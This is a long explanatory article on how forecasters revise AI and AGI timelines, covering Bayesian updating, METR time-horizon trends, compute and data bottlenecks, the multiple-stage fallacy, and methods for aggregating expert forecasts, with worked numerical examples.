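# How forecasters revise technology timelines: demonstrated capabilities versus identified bottlenecks

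## What is a timeline forecast, and what counts as evidence of capability or of a bottleneck?

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when a technology will reach some milestone, such as an AI system matching human professionals at their work or a quantum computer breaking a code in common use. Governments, companies and research funders use these forecasts to plan for technologies that do not exist yet, and forecasters revise them as news comes in. Much of that news is evidence of either capability or a bottleneck. Capability evidence, such as a benchmark score, a demonstration or a measured trend, shows what a technology can do. Bottleneck evidence shows that something the milestone needs is scarce, slow or missing, or that such a limit has eased. Most of the evidence on which kind moves forecasters more, and which has led to better forecasts, comes from the field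 of AI.

Suppose a panel of experts is forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning loosely an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. In one week they read that a new model has solved a class of mathematics problems that no earlier model could solve, and that the text used to train such models may run out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review whose prose was mostly drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, cites a 2024 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues that language models will have used up the stock of high-quality public text by some date between 2026 and 2032. Whether the panel should move its forecast earlier, later or not at all depends on what its members believed before, and on how surprising each item would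 be if AGI were near and if it were far off.

### A distribution over dates

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. These three dates are the quartiles of the distribution, and 2050 is the median date. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

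The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. With that chance included, the probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall probability therefore passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, around 2057 if it rises in a straight line. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of two separate questions as if one person had given both answers. Still, a headline median can be several years too early for a reader who doesn't notice the condition attached to it.

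A group's distribution can be wide because each member is unsure, or because the members are fairly sure of different things. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, separated these two sources of variation for the first three survey waves of the panel (LEAP). Uncertainty within each forecaster accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between forecasters for 51%. LEAP usually combines forecasts by taking the median of everyone's answers, which shows neither how unsure the forecasters are nor how much they disagree.

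### Two kinds of news, and where they blur

New evidence of AI capability arrived while the spring 2026 survey was open. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each one, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so most of the expected increase had appeared in under three weeks.

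The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains typical examples of bottleneck evidence. The public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and developers already train on datasets that approach this limit. On current trends, the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. The computing for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and is projected to cost $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judge, however, that American power construction can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, so energy is unlikely to stop the growth of computing power before the end of the decade.

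Whether something is a bottleneck depends on the milestone being forecast. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training before wide use. That delay matters a great deal when forecasting AI in hospitals, but hardly at all when forecasting what a model can do in a laboratory.

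The two kinds of evidence are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge across 57 subjects, measures capability. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in 2023, and many later frontier models clustered in the high 80s. The test may have left little room for higher scores, since human experts score only around 90%, and Sarma and colleagues consider it unclear whether the models had converged in ability or their developers had all optimised for the same target. Some readers will still take this plateau as a sign that the training method has run into a limit, and so treat a capability measurement as evidence of a bottleneck.

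A more efficient training method can be evidence both of capability and of an easing bottleneck. Bengio and colleagues point out that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably trained it with less computing power. The benchmark scores are evidence of capability, and the saving in computing power eases a bottleneck.

The imaginary panel's two items of news may overlap in the same way. In mathematics and programming, a model can propose solutions, a program can check them, and developers can train the next model on those that pass. Developers have already trained reasoning models on millions of such self-generated chains of steps. If the new mathematics result came from this process, it demonstrates a capability and also offers a partial way around the shortage of text. The method may not work far beyond subjects with checkable solutions. In creative writing or strategic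 planning, training on generated text risks "model collapse", in which errors compound from one generation of models to the next.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the panel a way to combine the two items without first deciding which label each deserves. Let H be the hypothesis that AGI arrives by 2040, say, and E a piece of news. The probability of H given E is P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), and the same formula holds for "not H". Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

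P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the new odds. The first bracket is the old odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the news if AGI is coming by 2040 divided by its probability if AGI is not coming by then.

Suppose a panel member starts at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. She judges the mathematics result twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2040 as if it does not, so the odds double to 6 to 7, a probability of about 46%. She then reads the report on the training data shortage and judges it half as likely if AGI arrives by 2040 as if it does not. The odds halve, and she is back at 30%. The calculation uses only these ratios, regardless of whether the evidence is about a capability or a bottleneck. If the ratios had been reversed, the shortage report would have raised her forecast.

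A few consequences follow that are easy to miss:

- An impressive result that everyone expected should move a forecast very little. If the panel member gave the mathematics result a 95% chance in one world and 90% in the other, the ratio is 1.06, and 30% becomes 31%.
- Silence counts too. Suppose she gave the result a 60% chance of appearing this year if AGI is coming by 2040 and 30% if not. Its appearance takes her from 30% to 46%, but a year without it should take her down to about 20%.
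- She may multiply the two ratios only if the second takes account of the first. If the mathematics result has already shown her that self-generated data works, the report on text is weaker evidence than it was. With a ratio of 0.8 in place of 0.5, she ends at about 41%.

Forecasters have to estimate the ratios themselves, because the rule does not specify them. Someone who thinks generated data will replace human text puts the ratio for the shortage report near 1 and barely changes their forecast, while someone who thinks it will fail outside mathematics changes theirs a lot. Both have followed the rule correctly. Some forecasters build models that combine trends with constraints so that their ratios depend less on intuition. Without such models, the ratios are judgements, and much of the disagreement over timelines is about them.

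### Scoring a forecast

Judging how good forecasters are requires comparing their forecasts with what happened. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance should occur. Calibration alone is a weak test, because on a set of questions where half the events occur, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

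The Brier score also rewards distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who answers only 90% or 10%, and is calibrated at both, averages 0.09.

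Under this score, a forecaster who believes the chance is q and reports p expects to score q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. She therefore does best by reporting what she believes, and a rule with this property is called "proper". Murphy and colleagues tie LEAP participants' pay to proper scoring rules, whereas many earlier surveys of AI experts paid the same for careless answers as for careful ones.

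Timeline forecasts need resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether and when the forecast event has happened. Without them, people with opposite views can each claim to have been right. These rules are hard to write. Murphy and colleagues dropped one of their questions, on the use of AI in school lessons, because so many participants had misread it.

Checking calibration also takes time. The spring 2026 survey included a question about the longest time horizon by the end of 2026, which will be resolved within months, and one about AGI before 2100, which could stay open for another 74 years. Even then, AGI would be a single event, which is not enough to show whether anyone is calibrated. Murphy and colleagues therefore mix near and distant questions, to see whether people who do well on the near ones hold distinctive views about the distant ones. This is sensible, but it assumes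 that skill carries over from near questions to distant ones, and Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions does not guarantee it on long-term, vague ones.

### Who makes the forecasts

Surveys of experts are the oldest systematic source. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a brief questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. A survey like that records opinion at one moment. LEAP began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Its organisers planned to survey them monthly for at least three years, so that a change in the median can reflect changed opinions rather than a change in who answered.

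Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government tournament on geopolitical questions. They spend longer on LEAP's surveys than the experts do (a median of 90 minutes, compared with 44), but few built their forecasting record on questions about technology. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting should count for more.

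Metaculus is an online platform where volunteers enter probabilities and dates without staking money. The site combines these into a community prediction that changes as people update, so it reflects news much faster than an annual survey. The prediction is well calibrated on resolved questions, though the evidence Sarma and colleagues cite for this is Metaculus's own track-record page.

In a real-money prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 30 cents implies a roughly 30% chance of that event. Traders lose money when they are wrong, which should make them careful, but a contract on a distant milestone locks up their capital for years. Few people trade such contracts, and a rich participant with an interest in the AI industry could move the price.

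Individuals and small teams also publish quantitative models. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report compared projected computing power with estimates of what the human brain uses, and got a median of around 2050. The research group Epoch AI later built the Direct Approach, which extrapolates historical trends. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model's default inputs give a median of 2036 for "transformative AI" and a 70% chance by 2050, but these figures are not the all-things-considered view of Epoch's staff. A model's output depends on its assumptions, and its builders may not believe all of them.

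### Different questions under one name

These forecasters rarely answer the same question, even when the headlines all refer to AGI.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community, early 2026 | The platform's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions of AGI | about 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Direct Approach, default inputs | Transformative AI: change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | 2036 | *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* |
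| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |

The two rows from the 2023 survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran, show medians 69 years apart for two milestones that sound nearly alike.

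The differences arise partly because platforms and markets need criteria that somebody can check, so they pick narrow ones, which are usually easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes market dates earlier than survey dates. Some forecasters also predict when a capability will first exist, while others predict when products will use it or when it will measurably affect the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

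The wording also determines which news is relevant. Under LEAP's definition, AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A fall in the price of running a model is therefore direct evidence about the date. In a footnote to its own post, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the target differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version sets no price limit, so the same fall in price would be much less relevant.

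## How should a demonstration and a constraint each change a forecast?

Many timeline forecasts start by continuing a trend, which then determines how much any piece of news should change the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, reached 3.1 hours in May 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. A working month is about 167 hours, or 54 times the May 2026 horizon, so reaching it would take about 5.75 doublings. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a working month in 23 months, in April 2028.

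Suppose a new model then appears with twice the horizon that the trend predicts. If growth continues at the old pace from this higher level, the milestone comes four months sooner, because one fewer doubling is needed. If the jump marks the start of faster growth, with a doubling every three months, getting from 3.1 hours to the milestone takes about 17 months instead of 23. Forecasters can't tell from one result which of these has happened. A model that lands exactly on the trend line should barely change the forecast, because the forecast already included it.

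### Counting a constraint twice, or not at all

A constraint acts on the inputs behind the trend. For example, Bengio and colleagues project rising costs for frontier training runs. A forecaster who adds a year to her dates because of this has probably counted the delay twice. Developers' spending was already climbing steeply while the horizon doubled, so the measured pace already includes any delay that rising costs caused.

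She should change her forecast because of the projection only if she concludes from it that developers can't keep raising their spending as fast as before. If the horizon's growth rate halves as a result, each doubling takes eight months, and the month-long milestone is 46 months away, in March 2030.

The opposite mistake is to ignore a coming slowdown. Developers enlarged their training datasets for years while public text was plentiful, so the trend is not evidence of what will happen once they have used it up. Anyone who extends the trend is assuming that the inputs will keep growing, which may be impossible.

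### From computing power to time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's trend. It starts from the observations that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and that the computing power OpenAI used for research and development also grew at a roughly constant exponential rate.

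Their first equation links the horizon Y to the computing power used in training, C, and the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

An algorithm that is twice as efficient is worth as much as twice the computing power. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve, where E is the computing power that researchers spend on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

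The exponent λ measures how much experiments help. A positive β means each further percentage gain is harder to find as the algorithms improve. If E grows steadily, these two effects eventually balance, and A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that reaching this balance takes only months at present rates, so they ignore the adjustment period.

Combining the equations gives the growth rate of the horizon:

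growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

Here ε is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more training computing power, with the algorithms held fixed. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, both grow at the same rate as the total, and the formula becomes:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total R&D computing power

Since the horizon and the total have both grown at constant rates, ε must have been constant too. As long as ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon.

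The causal claim comes from the equations. Two straight lines on a logarithmic chart could not establish it alone, because staff numbers and many other things also grew over those years. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for a constant ε in two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in computing power. After adjusting for differences in level between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon, and 95% after a further adjustment for how well each model's training data suited its size. The researchers had to infer most of these horizons from other benchmarks, and the relationship levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They describe the evidence as consistent with the theory but not decisive.

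The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projection, in which computing power grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Month-long tasks at 50% reliability then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability they arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require is still to come when the slowdown begins. If the levelling-off among the largest models is real, the delays are longer, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

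The seven-year figure depends heavily on how computing power grows after 2030, when OpenAI's projection ends. The simple trend puts even the 50% version in 2029, so a seven-year delay would put the 80% version in 2036 or later. Whitfill and colleagues assume that growth after 2030 continues at its 2029–2030 rate.

They also assume that computing power, not labour, limits algorithmic research. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve the algorithms, the better algorithms make better AI researchers, and progress accelerates without extra hardware. In an appendix they add human researchers to the model, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computing power then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small, but the check covers only human labour, and AI researchers could multiply much faster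 than a company can hire.

### What measurements have shown since

Measurements from 2026 cannot test a slowdown that starts in 2028, but they do provide evidence about how fast the horizon grows before then and whether it grows in proportion to computing power.

Growth has been faster than the seven-month trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised estimates from early 2026, puts it at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Some of the change came from remeasuring the same models. Using new tasks and software, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. These revisions make the trend line steeper without any new capability.

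A faster pace makes a 2028 slowdown matter much less. The table starts from tasks of 3.1 hours in May 2026 and shows when month-long tasks would reach 80% reliability.

| Doubling time at first | Trend continues | Growth halves in January 2028 | Growth halves at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | April 2028 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | May 2031 | January 2033 |

On the four-month trend, a slowdown that starts in January 2028 delays the forecast date by three months, because five of the 5.75 doublings will have happened by then. On the seven-month trend, the same slowdown delays it by 20 months. Two forecasters who agree about the coming shortage of computing power can therefore still disagree about how much it matters.

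The fast pace may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of it to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes a sizeable share of computing budgets. Developers can expand one part of a budget faster than the whole only while that part is small. A forecaster who extends the four-month doubling trend for years is assuming that something else will sustain the pace.

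Proportionality looks weaker after METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain. If this is right, AI labour already affects the pace of progress, an effect that Whitfill and colleagues' main model excludes.

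Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. It also warned that the index it relied on covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

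The time horizon has its own problems as a measure. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite then in use. A 167-hour milestone is far above that limit. Errors in the estimated level are fairly harmless. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR describes a correction that cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month at the four-month doubling pace.

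An error in the slope is more serious, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to suspect one. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easy stretch probably overstates how fast the later doublings will come.

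The forecast also depends on which tasks the trend describes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary of press coverage, exponential growth continued for some capabilities, but models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The four-month trend is a reasonable starting point for a milestone defined by checkable software tasks, but these results are a good reason to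 use a slower trend for a milestone defined by whole jobs.

### Multiplying a list of necessary steps

Some forecasters list everything that has to happen rather than building on a trend. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already deployed at scale, and set the cost limit at $25 an hour. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

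| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delay that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
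| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

Multiplying the first five probabilities gives about 1%, and accounting for the five possible derailments reduces that to 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the probability between about 10% and 45%.

Running costs are the largest obstacle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and give an 80% chance that the computation AGI needs will be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's. They estimate that 2023 computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expect hardware to improve by at most about a hundredfold in 15 years. AGI would then be affordable only if its software needed much less computation than they think the brain uses.

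### The multiple-stage fallacy

Such lists can go wrong in a way that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "multiple-stage fallacy". The blogger jefftk (2016) sets out Yudkowsky's three complaints in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. When people judge a later stage, they don't fully assume that the earlier ones have succeeded. They overlook alternative routes, so some of the "necessary" stages are not necessary. They also tend to give everything middling probabilities, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages at which Donald Trump's run for the 2016 Republican nomination could fail.

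A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of correlated steps as long as each one is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, because the probability of A and B is always P(A) × P(B | A). Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance and always succeed or fail together. The chance that both succeed is 0.5 × 1, or 50%, but someone who multiplies the two unconditional probabilities gets 25%. Conditioning this way is hard because few people revise their view of the world as much for an imagined success as they would for a real one.

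Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. They say their 46% for chips and power would be substantially lower if they didn't assume AGI was on the way. They also argue that conditioning can lower a probability, because governments are more likely to regulate, and countries more likely to fight, when AGI is close. I expect readers to accept the principle but still doubt the number, because two of the steps depend on the same unknown, which is how much computation AGI needs. If AGI can run for under $25 an hour, it probably needs relatively little computation, and therefore fewer new chip factories.

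Errors in middling probabilities are harder to guard against. The ten figures have a geometric mean of about 58%. If that mean were 79%, the product would be 10%, and at 93% it would be 50%. Few people can say with confidence whether such loosely defined steps are 58% or 79% likely, yet the choice changes the product 25-fold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework with ten multiplications is "almost fated to produce low odds" and invite readers to enter their own figures.

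The most serious objection to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* is that its method neglects alternative routes. In the forum discussion of the paper, a critic whom one of the authors addresses as Paul compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed variables is above its mean by requiring each variable to be above its own mean. The correct chance is 50%, but this requirement gives 1 in 32, because a high value in one variable can no longer make up for a low value in another. The reply was that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities. Paul answered that this does not help, and he is right about the example. Even if the five variables are independent and every conditional probability is correctly set at 50%, multiplying them gives the chance that all five are above their means, not the chance that their sum is.

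How far the example applies depends on which steps can compensate for one another. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and Paul argued that a sufficiently capable AI could make do with existing robot bodies. The paper's 16% accounts for some of this because it combines uncertainty about software and hardware. The paper then treats robots and chip production as further hurdles. Paul also noted that the list includes wars and other events that delay AGI, and suggested adding considerations that bring AGI closer.

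The author's reply on wars shows that the steps depend on one another. The 70% is the chance that no war delays AGI beyond 2043. Most wars would not, but the risk is as high as 30% because, on the paper's other estimates, AGI would arrive close to the deadline if it arrived at all. A reader who raises the probability of the early steps should therefore raise the later ones too, and the result will climb faster than it would if the reader changed one number at a time, as readers are invited to do.

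Both sides agreed that they disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself. The METR study of Anthropic supports the critic on this point, though it covers only one company's models on well-defined tasks. The strict definition still favours Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who say they would have given higher probabilities for AI that was merely as smart as humans, or that doubled world output.

jefftk reasonably objected that Yudkowsky's two examples, one of which was jefftk's own estimate for cryonics, were too little evidence to call the method of multiplying step probabilities a fallacy. Businesses routinely multiply the rates at which customers complete each step from first visit to purchase, and they get better estimates than they would by guessing the overall rate. But they can observe each rate many times, which nobody can do for the steps to AGI.

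*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the opposite error: listing alternative routes can make success look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten depend on the same breakthrough, the chance may be close to 10%.

### When another input can take its place

Whether a shortage stops progress depends on what else can do the same job. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that an input can become a bottleneck to the extent that it complements the others, so that adding more of the others achieves little without it. Where inputs are substitutes, a shortage of one raises costs and developers switch to another. For example, self-generated training data is a partial substitute for human text.

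Cunningham and colleagues illustrate a bottleneck with a training process made of two parts whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the parts, overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both parts start at 1, A is 0.5. If AI then makes the second part ten times as efficient without changing the first, A rises to 0.91. Even an infinite improvement in the second part would only raise A to 1, double its starting value. Progress looks rapid at first, then stalls until someone improves the first part. A forecaster who sees only the early gains will expect the rapid progress to continue.

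Judgement may be one such neglected part of AI research. Models that quickly write and test code help less if people still have to decide which experiments are worth running, and the useless evaluations in METR's update suggest that people still do. Time can be another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI could quickly learn tasks that require feedback from the physical world, citing self-driving cars. Paul replied that running 10,000 copies in parallel should cut the learning time at least tenfold. Parallel copies can save time where a simulation is accurate or many machines can gather experience at once, but they can't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for three years.

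As AI companies earn more, they can ease some constraints by buying more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues model this feedback loop alongside the one in which AI improves its own algorithms. They estimate that algorithmic progress would keep accelerating on its own, without more computing power or staff, if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9% per point, and rising.

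The most important substitution for Whitfill and colleagues' seven-year delay is between researchers and experimental computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how easily one can replace the other from changes in relative prices, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. If a large supply of AI researchers can get the same results from fewer experiments, the delay from a slowdown in computing power will be much shorter than seven years. If every new idea needs its own large training run, the extra researchers will mostly wait for the same chips.

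## How are many experts' dates combined into one?

Forecasters who disagree about whether AI researchers can make up for scarce chips may date the same milestone decades apart, but a survey or platform has to publish one date for the group. The method it uses to combine the forecasts, called an aggregation rule, can shift that date by ten years and also affects how much the group appears to react to news.

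Take five invented forecasters with these views of one milestone:

| Forecaster | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2031 | 2034 | 2037 | 90% |
| Ben | 2032 | 2036 | 2040 | 75% |
| Chloe | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 25% |
| Dev | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 | 10% |
| Eva | 2060 | 2080 | 2100 | 10% |

Each forecaster's odds grow at a steady rate. Ana's are even in 2034, 3 to 1 in 2037 and 9 to 1 in 2040, while Eva's take 20 years to triple. (The curves put a few per cent on dates before 2026, which the example ignores.)

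### Five methods applied to one group

There are n forecasters. Let Fᵢ(t) be the probability that forecaster i gives to the milestone happening by date t, and let Qᵢ(p) be the date by which she gives it probability p of happening.

The simplest method takes the median of everyone's median date:

T = median of Q₁(0.5), …, Qₙ(0.5)

Chloe is in the middle, so the group's date is 2050. It would still be 2050 if Eva had answered 2500.

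Another method fixes a date and averages the probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The experts' average probability for the milestone is 42% by 2040 and 50% by 2044. Ana and Ben are nearly sure it will happen by 2044, and their answers account for about 38 of the 50 percentage points.

Averaging quantiles fixes a probability instead and averages the dates:

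Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n

The five median dates average 2052, and the chance by 2040 is only 20%.

The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the nth root:

odds(t) = {[F₁(t) / (1 − F₁(t))] × … × [Fₙ(t) / (1 − Fₙ(t))]}^(1/n)

For 2040 the five odds are 9, 3, 1/3, 1/9 and 1/9. Their product is 1/9, and the fifth root of that gives group odds of 0.64, a probability of 39%. The group's odds become even in 2042. This method gives more weight to people with narrow ranges, because their odds change fastest from year to year. Ana's median date gets 40% of the weight here and Eva's gets 6%.

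Extremizing adjusts a combined probability p by pushing it away from 50%:

E(p) = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

Extremizing raises the odds to the power a. With a = 2, the linear pool's 42% becomes 34%. A probability of 50% stays at 50%, so extremizing leaves the median date at 2044 and only makes the group look more certain of it.

| Method | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
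| Median of each column | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 25% |
| Linear pool | 2035 | 2044 | 2064 | 42% |
| Linear pool, extremized (a = 2) | 2038 | 2044 | 2055 | 34% |
| Average of quantiles | 2043 | 2052 | 2061 | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2036 | 2042 | 2048 | 39% |

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl et al., 2013) shows that the linear pool and the quantile average always have the same mean. The quantile average is always narrower. Here both have a mean date of 2052, but their medians differ because the linear pool has a long tail of late dates.

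The two averages also treat a divided group differently. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates this with two bell curves, one centred on 1 with standard deviation 0.25 and the other centred on 3 with standard deviation 0.5. Averaging their probabilities gives two humps, while averaging their quantiles with equal weights gives one hump centred on 2, which is very unlikely under both original curves. A panel could split like this if half its members expected current methods to reach AGI soon and the rest thought AGI needed a discovery that was decades away. The quantile average would then centre on years that hardly anyone on the panel favoured.

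### Which method scores best?

Averaging people's single best guesses is hard to beat, and *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, explains why. If the true date is 2045, Ana's 2034 and Dev's 2060 are wrong by 11 and 15 years, but their average, 2047, is wrong by only two. If the true date is 2070, both guesses are too early, and the average is wrong by 23 years, which is also the mean of their two errors. The averaged date is therefore never further off than the members are on average. Averaging whole distributions is less straightforward, because disagreement between members widens the combined distribution.

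Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the two kinds of average on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022) summarises a later study by Busetti that also favoured averaging quantiles when the individual forecasts had large biases. But *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) cites a 2021 paper that advises against averaging quantiles, and suggests testing both methods in each application.

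The choice of method depends partly on how well the forecasters judge their own uncertainty. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that if each expert's range has the right width, the linear pool's range is too wide. The extra width can be useful if the experts are overconfident. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* favours taking the median probability at each date, which it finds better calibrated than the linear pool when experts are independent and individually well calibrated. Under certain conditions, this gives the same result as taking the median date at each probability, and both methods give Chloe's answers for the invented group.

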